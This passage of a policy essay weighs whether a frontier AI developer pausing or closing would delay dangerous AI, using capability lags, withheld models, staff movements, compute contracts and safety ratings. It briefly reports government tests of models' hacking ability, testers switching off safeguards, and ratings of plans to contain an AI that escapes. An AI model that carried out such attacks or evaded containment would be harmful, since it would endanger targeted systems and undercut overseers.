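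These figures depend on when companies release their models, which can be long after they build them. OpenAI first showed a version of its o3 model in December 2024 and released o3 in April 2025. xAI passed o3's score that July with Grok 4, less than three months after o3's release but more than six months after the first demonstration.

Unreleased models can also be closer in capability than the public ones. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture that a basic logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponentially longer to solve as it grows. OpenAI published its refutation on October 26. Anthropic then posted its own and said that an internal Claude model had found the central algorithm on October 16, so the model can't have copied OpenAI's published proof. If either company had not existed, the other would probably have published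 the same result within weeks.

This is only one result, and both companies had reason to try their best models on famous problems whose solutions a computer can check. Still, it suggests that one American company's exit might delay progress in some areas by much less than three and a half months.

### Between the United States and China

Chinese developers are further behind, though estimates of the gap vary. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, put the US lead at about six months in October, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, the writer Dan Wang put it at six to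 nine months in November.

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model was about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI found that it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old. These are some of CAISI's results, with OpenAI's best model at the time for comparison:

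| Test | Available to developers? | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | Yes | 96% | 90% |
| Fixing real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | Yes | 81% | 74% |
| Contest mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | Yes | 100% | 97% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set) | Mostly not | 79% | 46% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | No | 78% | 44% |

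DeepSeek's model is close behind on the public tests and far behind on the other two. One explanation is that developers train their models to do well on tests they can see. Another is that the public tests have become too easy to separate a good model from an excellent one.

CAISI also scored the models on a single scale where every 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek's model 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times as high. CAISI is an agency of the US government, one of the two rivals, but it chose its tests before seeing the results, whereas DeepSeek chose which results to report.

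The same disagreement arose over Moonshot's Kimi K3, which came out on July 16. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that the model beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI in tests of front-end coding (building the visible part of websites and apps). The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that the model had overturned the conventional estimate of a six-to-eight-month gap.

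A week after Kimi K3's release, British and American government testers published a less flattering assessment of its hacking ability, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In 41 tasks, a model had to turn a known flaw in the software behind the Chrome browser into a working attack. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack, which lets the attacker run any code on the target, while the best models managed it in 20 of the 41 tasks on average. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5.

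A developer that withholds a model because it is good at hacking should care about how far rivals lag at hacking. A single figure for the gap between two countries doesn't show this, because Kimi K3 could be weeks behind at building websites and many months behind at breaking into networks.

The gap for Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, also depends on the index used. By the reading of Epoch's index mentioned earlier, in October it reached a level that an American model had reached six months before. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that it took 93 days to match an American model on a different index. On a third index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, it trailed the best closed models by 11 to 12 points.

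Leads expressed as percentages are harder still to interpret. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index called the gap "effectively closed" because Anthropic's best model led by only 2.7% in March, according to Business Today (2026). That lead could amount to a week or half a year, depending on how quickly scores on that measure rise.

Models whose weights anyone can download have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), the technology analyst Chris McGuire called Kimi K3 probably both the best Chinese model and the best open one, so the open-model gap and the Chinese gap now largely concern the same models. Epoch's seven-month average for Chinese models goes back to 2023, so the shorter average may mean that Chinese companies have been catching up.

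Four months matters a good deal to a company that withholds a model for fear of misuse. Once a comparable open model is released, nobody can recall it, and users can remove its safeguards. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks when the government testers asked it to.

### What a month is worth

METR, which evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. In November 2026 METR reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a leading developer's models can complete tasks about 3.2 times as long as those of a developer six months behind. Public models can now complete tasks of up to 27 hours, so the follower's models could complete tasks of about eight and a half hours. The gap of three and a half months between leading American companies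 is roughly one doubling.

The factor depends heavily on the doubling time. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* gives a doubling time of seven months for software development and five for cybersecurity. A six-month lag would then mean a factor of only 1.8 for software development and 2.3 for cybersecurity.

The conversion also assumes that a follower is equally far behind at everything. METR's tasks are mostly software, and CAISI's results suggest that Chinese models do worse on some software tests than on others.

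If progress is speeding up, a lag of the same number of months means a larger gap in capability. Epoch puts the average gap between open and closed models this year at eight index points, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI took more than eight months to go from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, but eight points now corresponds to a lag of about four months.

The number of doublings matters less for safety than it may seem. If people do the alignment research, a six-month delay gives them six months of work however capable the models are. The number of doublings matters more if AI models do much of the research, because a company that can use the leading model then gets more done in the same time.

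### What keeps followers close

Followers need computing power, and Wang estimates that America has about seven times as much as China. Brookings, another Washington think tank, attributes China's shortage partly to American export controls on advanced chips and partly to limited capital. Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, or less than $18 billion a year, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025.

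Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, told a House committee that export controls were the main obstacle to China's reaching parity, and perhaps the only one. He quoted DeepSeek's founder, who said the company's problem had never been funding but "the embargo on high-end chips". Computing power sets how fast a follower can advance on its own. If American companies stopped training, that alone wouldn't ease DeepSeek's chip shortage or speed it up, though rivals might be able to acquire the American companies' chips.

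Rivals also learn from the research that leading developers publish. Fist testified that DeepSeek had based its core approach on discoveries by American researchers. A company that stops can't withdraw a method it has already published, but it won't discover new ones for others to use. This effect might be small if only one company stops, since university researchers and the remaining companies will continue to publish.

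Distillation depends on the leader more directly, since the follower needs outputs from the leader's model to train on. It may spare the follower much of the leader's trial and error. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports Anthropic's statement in July that Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap through unauthorised distillation. Anthropic stands to gain from restrictions on its competitors, which is a reason to treat its claim cautiously.

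If distillation is as important as Anthropic says, followers should do worst at whatever they can't ask a leading model about. Kimi K3's results fit this. The government testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full hacking ability, but customers use versions with the safeguards on, so Moonshot could have learned website design from those versions much more easily than how to write attacks. However, Moonshot may instead have put more effort into web design because customers pay for it.

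A leading developer also helps rivals by proving that something works. In September 2024 OpenAI released a model that it had trained to reason at length before answering. It didn't fully explain how, but the release showed other developers that the effort was worth making. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, in January 2025 and published its method.

A developer that wants to stop work and warn governments about a dangerous capability has to say what its model can do, and its rivals will hear the warning too. Rivals learn less from a vague warning, but it is also less convincing to governments.

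If the leader stops, followers lose new methods to copy, new models to distil and new proof of what is possible, but they keep their chips and everything the leader has already released. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that a slowdown in the United States "would also slow down China", partly because American companies would have less capable models. The effect should be weaker between American companies, because Google and OpenAI have large computing budgets and research programmes of their own and presumably rely much less on Anthropic's models than a company that distils them does.

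### Whether a country can slow down only by as much as it leads

In his January essay, Amodei described democracies' lead over authoritarian countries as a buffer. He argued that if export controls slow those countries down, democracies can use the extra time to build AI more carefully and still finish first. On this view, without an agreement, democracies can delay only as long as their lead lasts. Amodei told ChinaTalk that people who say China will "just jump ahead" if America slows down are absolutely right. He gave two reasons for wanting to stay ahead: authoritarian governments would use powerful AI badly, and without a lead the two sides would be racing.

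America's current lead is too short to provide the extra time Amodei wants for alignment work. In September he wrote that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used it to work on alignment. Most current estimates put the American lead at six to nine months. Anthropic has argued that America and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by ending both distillation and the evasion of export controls. That would be long enough for Amodei's extra year or two, but only if America used up nearly all of it.

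Abu Baker draws a more modest conclusion from the same evidence, citing an Institute for Progress analysis of the gap. On this view, American companies could slow down for about a month without losing their lead, so they could begin before any international agreement. The American Enterprise Institute's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) also argues that America has room to slow down, but says the country must seriously pursue Chinese restraint in return.

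All of this treats the follower's speed as fixed. Suppose that the leader is *X* months from building something dangerous and its nearest rival is *L* months behind. If the leader stops, the rival first spends *L* months catching up, at its usual pace because the leader's existing models are still there to learn from. After that it has nobody to follow. If it then moves at a fraction *u* of its old speed, it needs another *X*/*u* months. The leader's exit delays the danger by this many months:

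*L* + *X*(1/*u* − 1)

Suppose a leader stops 12 months short of a danger, with a rival six months behind. If the rival keeps its old speed, the danger arrives six months later than it would have. If the rival slows after reaching the point where the leader stopped, the delay is 12 months at two-thirds of its old speed and 18 months at half. The speeds are invented, but the example shows that a modest dependence on the leader can matter more than the measured lag.

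The delay could also be shorter than the lag. If gaining the leader's customers, staff or chips made the rival 20% faster once it had caught up, the delay would fall from six months to four.

By assumption, the rival catches up in *L* months if America stops, whatever the value of *u*, so the formula doesn't show that America could stop for a year and keep its lead. Amodei is therefore roughly right about a complete halt by one side, if the aim is to stay in front. He may be too pessimistic about slowing down, because a leader that slows down without stopping stays ahead for longer than one that stops, and a follower that depends on the leader slows down too.

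For a single American company, *L* is about three and a half months or less, and *u* is probably close to one. In the three-developer example from the previous section, the careful company's exit had to delay the first dangerous system by about 13 months to break even, assuming it caused a delay only when that company would otherwise have built the system. The measured lags between American companies are far shorter than that. For such a company to break even, its exit would also need another effect, such as slowing its rivals, persuading them to be more careful or bringing in a government.

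### Models that developers withheld

Developers have occasionally finished a model and withheld it, and what rivals did next gives some evidence of how quickly a withheld model is replaced. In all four cases below, the developer kept its staff and continued its research, so the cases can suggest how soon someone else offers a similar product, but not how fast the field would move without that developer.

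In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually convincing text. It released only a small version because it feared people would use the full one to produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), on November 5.

In August 2019, about six months after OpenAI announced GPT-2 and withheld the full model, two young computer scientists at Brown University published a model of the same size. They had trained it with roughly $50,000 worth of cloud computing. That month Nvidia also announced a model more than five times as large. OpenAI had published a paper describing its approach, so the Brown pair mainly had to collect similar text from the web and pay for the training.

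OpenAI did get several months to watch for misuse, though it didn't announce a policy of releasing the model in stages until May. But the case is a poor guide to today's frontier, because $50,000 doesn't come close to paying for a leading model in 2026, and only a handful of companies could replace one. The case also offers little evidence about whether rivals would have built GPT-2 at the same time if OpenAI had never announced it.

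Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and the technology industry began racing to produce chatbots. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, shortly before Google opened its own chatbot to the public.

OpenAI had no access to Anthropic's chatbot and developed a similar one independently, which supports the first premise of the "someone else will build it" argument. The second premise, that others would build it at about the same time, has less support. Anthropic's restraint may have postponed the chatbot race by about half a year, which is long compared with the lags above. This is uncertain, because a chatbot from a little-known company might not have attracted the same attention.

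In April 2026 Anthropic gave a limited group of organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could find and fix flaws in their software before others had similar tools. Mythos was the first model to get all the way through the simulated company network on which UK AISI and CAISI later tested Kimi K3.

By July 23, when UK AISI and CAISI published that test, four publicly released closed models had also completed the network. The best two did so in six and seven of ten attempts. Some of the four may have been Anthropic's own, since the company released Claude Fable 5 in June. Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot was due to publish a few days later, completed it once in ten attempts. In less than four months, a capability that Anthropic had rationed had appeared, in a weak and unreliable form, in a model meant for public download.

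The network was an easy target because nobody was defending it, setting off an alarm carried no penalty, and the designers had deliberately left a way in. Kimi K3 never succeeded at the harder task of turning flaws in Chrome into complete attacks. A defender with early access to Mythos would have had about three months before an open model could sometimes break into a weakly protected network, and longer before one could do the harder task. Other closed models got through the network sooner.

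OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. In late September, news came out that the company had shelved the model because it fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. Anthropic and Moonshot both released new models over the next six weeks, but they might well have done so anyway.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The company that had withheld the model was therefore one of the first to replace it, and customers waited only about a month longer than planned. The case is nearly useless as a test of how rivals respond, because a month is well within the usual gap between two companies' releases, and a rival would barely have time to notice an opening and train a model to fill it.

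The cases are also few, and people remember them partly because the models were famous. If a company had quietly abandoned a line of research and nobody else had pursued it, there would be no replacement to time, and probably nobody would have reported the decision. So the known cases may exaggerate how reliably others replace what a developer withholds.

### Customers that developers refused

When a developer has refused a customer, replacement has taken anything from hours to more than a year.

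Google worked on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. After thousands of Google employees signed a letter of protest, the company said in June 2018 that it wouldn't renew the contract, which ran until 2019. The programme continued with other contractors. By the end of 2019 the data-analysis company Palantir had reportedly taken over work that Google had given up, and in 2024 Palantir won a Maven contract worth up to $480 million.

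Google's withdrawal may have slowed the project for a while, but it didn't end it. The Pentagon could look for a replacement while Google was still working on the project, which would have reduced any interruption. Google adopted principles in 2018 that ruled out building AI for weapons, but dropped that commitment in February 2025.

Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department in early 2026 moved much faster. The company refused to let the department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. On February 27, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply AI for the department's classified networks.

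The government signed OpenAI faster than it could phase out Claude. The president gave the Defense Department and some other agencies six months to stop using Claude, presumably because they had built it into systems they couldn't change quickly. OpenAI said its agreement ruled out the two uses Anthropic had objected to. If the terms are as strict in practice as OpenAI said, the government replaced Anthropic without getting everything Anthropic had refused.

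The department could switch so quickly because OpenAI had a model of similar quality ready to sell. Switching would have been harder if the department had needed a capability that only one company had, as was briefly the case with Claude Mythos Preview in April. Anthropic also kept training new models throughout the dispute, so OpenAI only had to replace it as the department's supplier.

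## Where the staff, computing power and money would go

If a developer closed, its engineers, computing power and money would become available to others. Rivals that obtained most of them could speed up, which would shorten the delay the closure was meant to cause. A company that pauses can keep much of what it has, so rivals should gain less from a pause than from a closure.

### Where engineers go

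Some of the best recent data come from Zeki Data, a British firm that tracks people who work on AI. Nolan (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* that Zeki used public information from August 2026 to follow 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. Of those who had left Google DeepMind in the previous 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. At least 60% therefore went to competitors, and some of the others founded AI companies.

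These people chose to leave, but a closure would also force out people who had been happy to stay, including some who might refuse to work for a less careful company.

The venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) used LinkedIn profiles to estimate how many new employees stayed for two years. The table shows SignalFire's estimates alongside Zeki's ratios of hires to departures.

| Company | Stayed two years (SignalFire) | Hires per departure (Zeki) |
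|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 in 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | about 2 in the third quarter of 2026 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 in 2025 |
| Meta | 64% (whole company) | 3 in 2025 |

SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as the other way, and nearly 11 times as likely to move from DeepMind to Anthropic as the reverse. The ratios don't show how many people moved, and they partly reflect Anthropic's smaller size, since it had fewer people to lose. The next edition (SignalFire, 2026) has no retention figures for individual AI companies.

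Rivals could probably absorb a large company's staff. According to the *AI Talent Benefits & Compensation Guide 2026*, OpenAI planned to grow from 4,500 employees to 8,000 by the end of the year, and Anthropic had an estimated 3,000 to 5,000 in May. If Anthropic had closed then, OpenAI's planned growth alone would have made room for much of its workforce, though OpenAI wouldn't have needed exactly the same mix of jobs.

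Employment contracts may delay some moves. John Jumper, a Nobel laureate, left DeepMind for Anthropic in June 2026 but reportedly has a year of garden leave, which is paid leave during which he can't start his new job. California law makes most agreements not to join a competitor unenforceable, so engineers at the American companies can usually move sooner. A company that had closed would also have little reason to keep paying people on garden leave.

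Some staff might go abroad. *又一顶级华人研究员离职！人效比只有Anthropic一半，OpenAI后院起火* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes reports that a researcher who led the development of ChatGPT's voice feature had left OpenAI and returned to China, possibly to join Tencent. Tencent hadn't confirmed this. One case doesn't show how many people would move, but if an American developer closed, Chinese developers could benefit as well as American ones.

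### The weekend OpenAI nearly emptied

OpenAI nearly lost most of its staff in November 2023. Its board dismissed Sam Altman on a Friday. By the end of Monday, 747 of the company's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit and join Microsoft unless the remaining directors resigned and reinstated him, The Irish Times reported in *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). According to buzb.uz's *More Than 700 OpenAI Employees Threaten To Quit*, the letter claimed that Microsoft had promised them all jobs. Jones (2023) reports in *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* that the chief executive of Salesforce, a business software company, was also trying to recruit them.

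Altman returned within days, so the employees never had to move. But a rival employer needed only three days to offer jobs to nearly all of a frontier developer's staff. Moving as a team, they would have kept more of their ability to work together than if they had scattered.

Microsoft was unusually well placed to make the offer because it was OpenAI's largest investor, already supplied its computing power and had rights to its technology. The employees were also bargaining. They risked little by signing, and most presumably wanted Altman back more than they wanted to work for Microsoft.

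In their letter, they complained that the directors had told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed would be consistent with its mission. If a board closed a frontier developer against its employees' wishes, most of them might well continue the work elsewhere, though they would be less likely to if they shared the board's fears. A company that intends to stop for safety reasons therefore gains a lot by convincing its staff first.

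### Companies founded by people who left

Employees who leave a developer can also start a new one. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Their departure may have slowed OpenAI for a while, but OpenAI still released ChatGPT in 2022, and Anthropic is now one of its two main American rivals. If the founders had stayed, there would probably be one fewer frontier developer today.

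Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. The company said it would sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. Within about three months, it had raised $1 billion while employing roughly ten people. A company without products puts less commercial pressure on its rivals, but it is pursuing the same technology, and outsiders find it hard to tell how close it is to succeeding.

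Thinking Machines, which OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati launched in 2025, lost many of its researchers to other developers. Keenable, whose software compiles lists from public reports, counted 30 moves between ten frontier labs from January to early September 2026. Ten of the people who moved had left Thinking Machines, including five co-founders who returned to OpenAI.

People have also left DeepMind to found companies. David Silver, who helped create its Go-playing program AlphaGo, started Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round, according to Nolan. Reflection AI, also founded by former DeepMind researchers, agreed to pay SpaceX $150 million a month for computing power through 2029 (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX Reflection AI deal*). Such companies can bring new money into the field, so a departure may increase the total resources behind AI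 even if it slows the company that loses staff.

All these founders wanted to keep building AI. People who left because they wanted everyone to stop would be less likely to start a competitor. But Anthropic's founders were worried about safety too, so concern about AI doesn't reliably stop people from building it.

### Keeping staff through a pause

Irving's proposal to move staff to alignment and products would avoid releasing them all at once, but some would leave anyway. If a fifth of employees normally leave within two years, in line with SignalFire's figure for Anthropic, the company would lose about 5% of its staff during a six-month pause even if nobody left because of it.

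A pause could drive away engineers who want to train the best models. A rich rival can also recruit people from a company that hasn't paused. Keenable's *Meta pulled 22 researchers in 2025* lists 42 publicly reported moves between frontier developers since January 2025. Fifteen of the people went straight from OpenAI to Meta, most of them that summer. Amodei refused to match Meta's offers to Anthropic's engineers and said employees were staying anyway, according to OODA Loop. Anthropic was then growing fast, and its shares were gaining value. Employees would have less reason to stay for shares they would forfeit by leaving if a pause made investors doubt what those shares were worth.

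### When one person resigns

When an employee resigns, a popular employer can fill the job, but the replacement doesn't usually make up for the whole loss. The company presumably hired the person it thought best, so the next candidate may be somewhat less able, and the job stands empty in the meantime. According to the compensation guide, specialised AI jobs with a base salary below $200,000 take an average of 114 days to fill, and senior research jobs at frontier developers can take considerably longer.

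Suppose a job stays empty for four months and the new employee is 80% as productive as the one who left. Over two years, the company gets the equivalent of 16 months of the former employee's work instead of 24, a loss of a third. The resignation can therefore slow the company even if "someone else will do my job" is true. The numbers in this example are invented, apart from the rough length of the vacancy.

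When an employee resigns from an AI company, the industry may lose less than the company does. If the employee joins a rival, most of their work continues there. If the company hires the replacement from a rival, that rival then has a vacancy to fill. A resignation slows the industry most when the employee stops working on AI altogether.

An engineer who makes models more capable, and who thinks this is dangerous, has more reason to quit if nobody else could do the work as well. An alignment researcher who thinks the work reduces the danger has more reason to stay if they are hard to replace. If they left, a less worried replacement might accept weaker evidence that a model is safe.

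Jacob Coxon, who did capability work on pretraining at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and said he was leaving the industry altogether, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He argued that researchers at the companies can see the hazards but carry on because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop.

Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months, so the company probably lost little when he left. He left two months before any of his shares would have vested, which made it harder to accuse him of promoting the company, though he still had equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that his announcement had over 115 million views by the next day. He told Mills he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but feared it would come under pressure to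 cut corners.

Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, replied publicly that Coxon was right about the danger. By early October, *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) was describing a revolt by elite researchers inside the frontier companies. In November Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run.

Coxon deserves only part of the credit for this, since the employees' petition and OpenAI's disclosure of the break-in had already come in July. His resignation clearly drew attention to a worry that many of his colleagues already had, but it's much harder to tell whether it delayed any training. Mills notes that other researchers, particularly at Google, had also resigned over safety, usually after years at their companies, so Coxon's huge audience isn't a guide to what the next person who resigns can expect.

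### Who controls the chips

Anthropic's prospectus for its stock-market listing gives unusual detail about a frontier developer's computing power. The cloud companies own the data centres and chips that its models run on, as Kahn (2026) explains in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, sets out the terms of the largest contracts:

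| Supplier | What Anthropic agreed to spend | Until | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | July 2033 | Only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | April 2036 | Only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | May 2033 | As above, but it can also cancel capacity that never arrives |
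| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | 90 days' notice, after first periods that end in January and March 2027 |

An amended filing raised the minimum for Google to $121.3 billion, Sean (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*.

Several of these suppliers could use the chips to compete with Anthropic or rent them to its competitors. Google builds Gemini and SpaceXAI builds Grok. Cape Fear Advisors reports in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that Microsoft was OpenAI's largest supplier of computing power in 2025.

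If Anthropic closed and stopped paying for its computing capacity, its suppliers would take the capacity back and look for other customers. As long as it kept paying, it could presumably keep the capacity from its rivals, even if it left the chips idle, but that would be very expensive. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion of Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, falls due in the 12 months after September 30. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, though it was growing very quickly.

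A paused company would therefore need to keep selling its existing models. It would also have many spare chips, since Kahn puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure for research at $9.7 billion in that half-year, compared with $2.4 billion for serving customers. The company could use them for alignment research or cheaper service. It might also be tempted to reduce its losses by letting a supplier rent them to somebody else. Rivals would then benefit from the pause almost as much as from a closure.

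### How soon a rival could use them

One developer's computing power can quickly pass to another. SpaceX wanted to use the Colossus 1 data centre for Grok, but had trouble connecting it to its other sites and rented it to Anthropic instead, Constantin (2026) reports in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*. The partnership became public in early May 2026. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reports that the capacity was to increase through May and June, after which Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month.

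Anthropic was eager for the chips because it had been rationing its customers' use at peak hours, according to *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab* (Alderson, 2026). *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November, SpaceX made more than half its money by renting AI computing power to the two companies.

SpaceX was struggling to use its own chips and handed them to two stronger rivals. The first transfer took a couple of months at most. SpaceX was still training its next Grok model at a second site, according to the filing Willison (2026) quotes.

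Other transfers could take longer. PitchBook (2026), which does research for investors, estimates that an emergency move off SpaceX's machines would cost Anthropic $3–5 billion in duplicate capacity, changes to its systems and slower performance. A rival taking over Anthropic's machines would have to do some of the same work. Google could move quickly onto the chips it designed, but a company whose software runs on Nvidia's chips would first have to adapt that software.

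Rivals might never get all the computing capacity that Anthropic has ordered but that hasn't been built. Anthropic has agreed to buy capacity on Google's chips for delivery between 2028 and 2031, at an estimated cost of $125–150 billion. If Anthropic closed, suppliers might cancel some planned data centres. When chips are scarce, as they are now, other buyers would probably take the capacity instead. But if demand weakened, the industry would end up with less computing power than it would have had. The replacement of computing power could therefore shrink over time, unlike the replacement of oil.

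### Customers and investors

Customers' money would move fastest. Kahn reports that businesses that pay by usage provided about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, and that many can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. If Anthropic closed, OpenAI and Google would probably gain much of that revenue within weeks and could spend some of it on training. If Anthropic paused instead, customers could stay until a rival's model was clearly better.

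Investors can redirect future funding. They can't take back what they have already spent on shares, though they can sell the shares to someone else. Google had agreed to provide Anthropic with up to $20 billion more, and Amazon up to $15 billion, if Anthropic met certain conditions. If Anthropic closed before meeting them, Google could put that money into Gemini, and Amazon might back another developer or spend its money on something other than AI.

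Investors have usually been eager to fund new AI companies when well-known researchers leave a developer to start them, as they did with Silver's company. During the crisis at OpenAI, the company's investors tried to restore Altman, according to the South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. But in those cases investors had no reason to think AI itself had become a bad investment. They might react differently if a leading developer closed because it believed its product could kill everyone, since they might expect governments to restrict its rivals.

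A closure could also lead Anthropic to default on its suppliers, who are counting on hundreds of billions of dollars from it. As Zinner points out, a right to payment doesn't guarantee that the company will have the money. A default might make lenders more cautious about every developer's data centres, which could slow the rivals that were hiring Anthropic's engineers. If Anthropic paused but kept paying its bills, it would free fewer resources but be less likely to frighten lenders. This is speculation, because no frontier developer of this size has failed.

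### How much faster rivals would become

The formula in the previous section can show how these transfers change the delay. Suppose a company with a quarter of the frontier's staff and computing power closes when it is 12 months from building a dangerous system, and its rivals are three and a half months behind. If 60% of its resources pass to them, their resources grow by 20%. If research speed also rises with the square root of resources, the rivals work about 10% faster once they have caught up to where the company stopped. The closure then delays the dangerous system by about two and a half months, instead of the three and a half it would without the transfers.

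Even if rivals obtained all of the company's resources, a delay of about 1.9 months would remain on these assumptions, because the rivals would still have to catch up first. If speed rose in full proportion to resources, the delay would be only two weeks.

Former employees could shorten the catch-up time, however, because they would know which methods had worked. If they cut it from three and a half months to two, the first of those delays would shrink from 1.9 months to less than two weeks. A pause that retains employees keeps their knowledge, as well as their labour, from rivals, which may be its largest advantage over a closure.

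Better data could narrow the range considerably. Zeki's published figures show where people went after leaving DeepMind, but not after leaving Anthropic or OpenAI, and they don't show how many gave up AI work. Outsiders also don't know how quickly a new employee's knowledge speeds up a rival, or whether contracts would let a paused developer sublet its chips. The companies could use their own records to answer some of these questions, and to work out how long they took to replace people like Coxon and how good the replacements were.

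## Whether the developers who would take over are less careful

If a developer closes and its staff, chips and customers go to its rivals, the effect on safety depends on how careful those rivals are. They would mainly be OpenAI and Google if Anthropic closed, and they would be Chinese developers if every US developer closed.

### The ratings

The fullest comparison of companies' safety practices is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on AI. Its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, using 37 indicators in six areas, and seven outside experts did the grading. They included Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. They graded against fixed standards on the American scale, where an A is worth 4.0 and an F is worth nothing.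 Each company's score is its average across the six areas, three of which appear here:

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C− | F |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | F | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | F | D− | F |
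| xAI | F (0.65) | D− | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F |

Anthropic scores highest, but if OpenAI and Google took over its work in equal parts, the work would pass to companies that score only about half a letter grade lower on average. Most of Anthropic's lead comes from its governance, its openness and its record on current harms. Anthropic and OpenAI get matching letter grades in risk assessment, which covers how well a company tests its models for dangerous abilities, and in existential safety, which covers how well it has prepared for AI that could match or surpass people. OpenAI is slightly ahead on risk assessment.

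Scores fall quickly below the top three. The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. This matters if Anthropic exits, because xAI's parent company, SpaceX, would get back the chips it rents to Anthropic.

The index may exaggerate these gaps, because it rewards disclosure. The institute relied mostly on public documents and couldn't verify what companies claimed. It also sent companies a survey, and the five that answered are the top five in the ranking. The indicators include answering the survey and endorsing a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it's safe. A careful company that was secretive and opposed a ban would score badly. Moonshot, which made the best Chinese model of the summer, isn't in the index.

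Other ratings don't add much independent evidence. The institute took its criteria for safety frameworks from SaferAI, a nonprofit that also ranks them, so agreement between their ratings would be weak confirmation. Another group, Guidelight AI Standards, graded what five companies had published about containing an AI that escapes. According to a summary by the design firm ZURB, OpenAI came first with 3 out of 5, while Anthropic and Meta scored lowest.

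### Promises and practice

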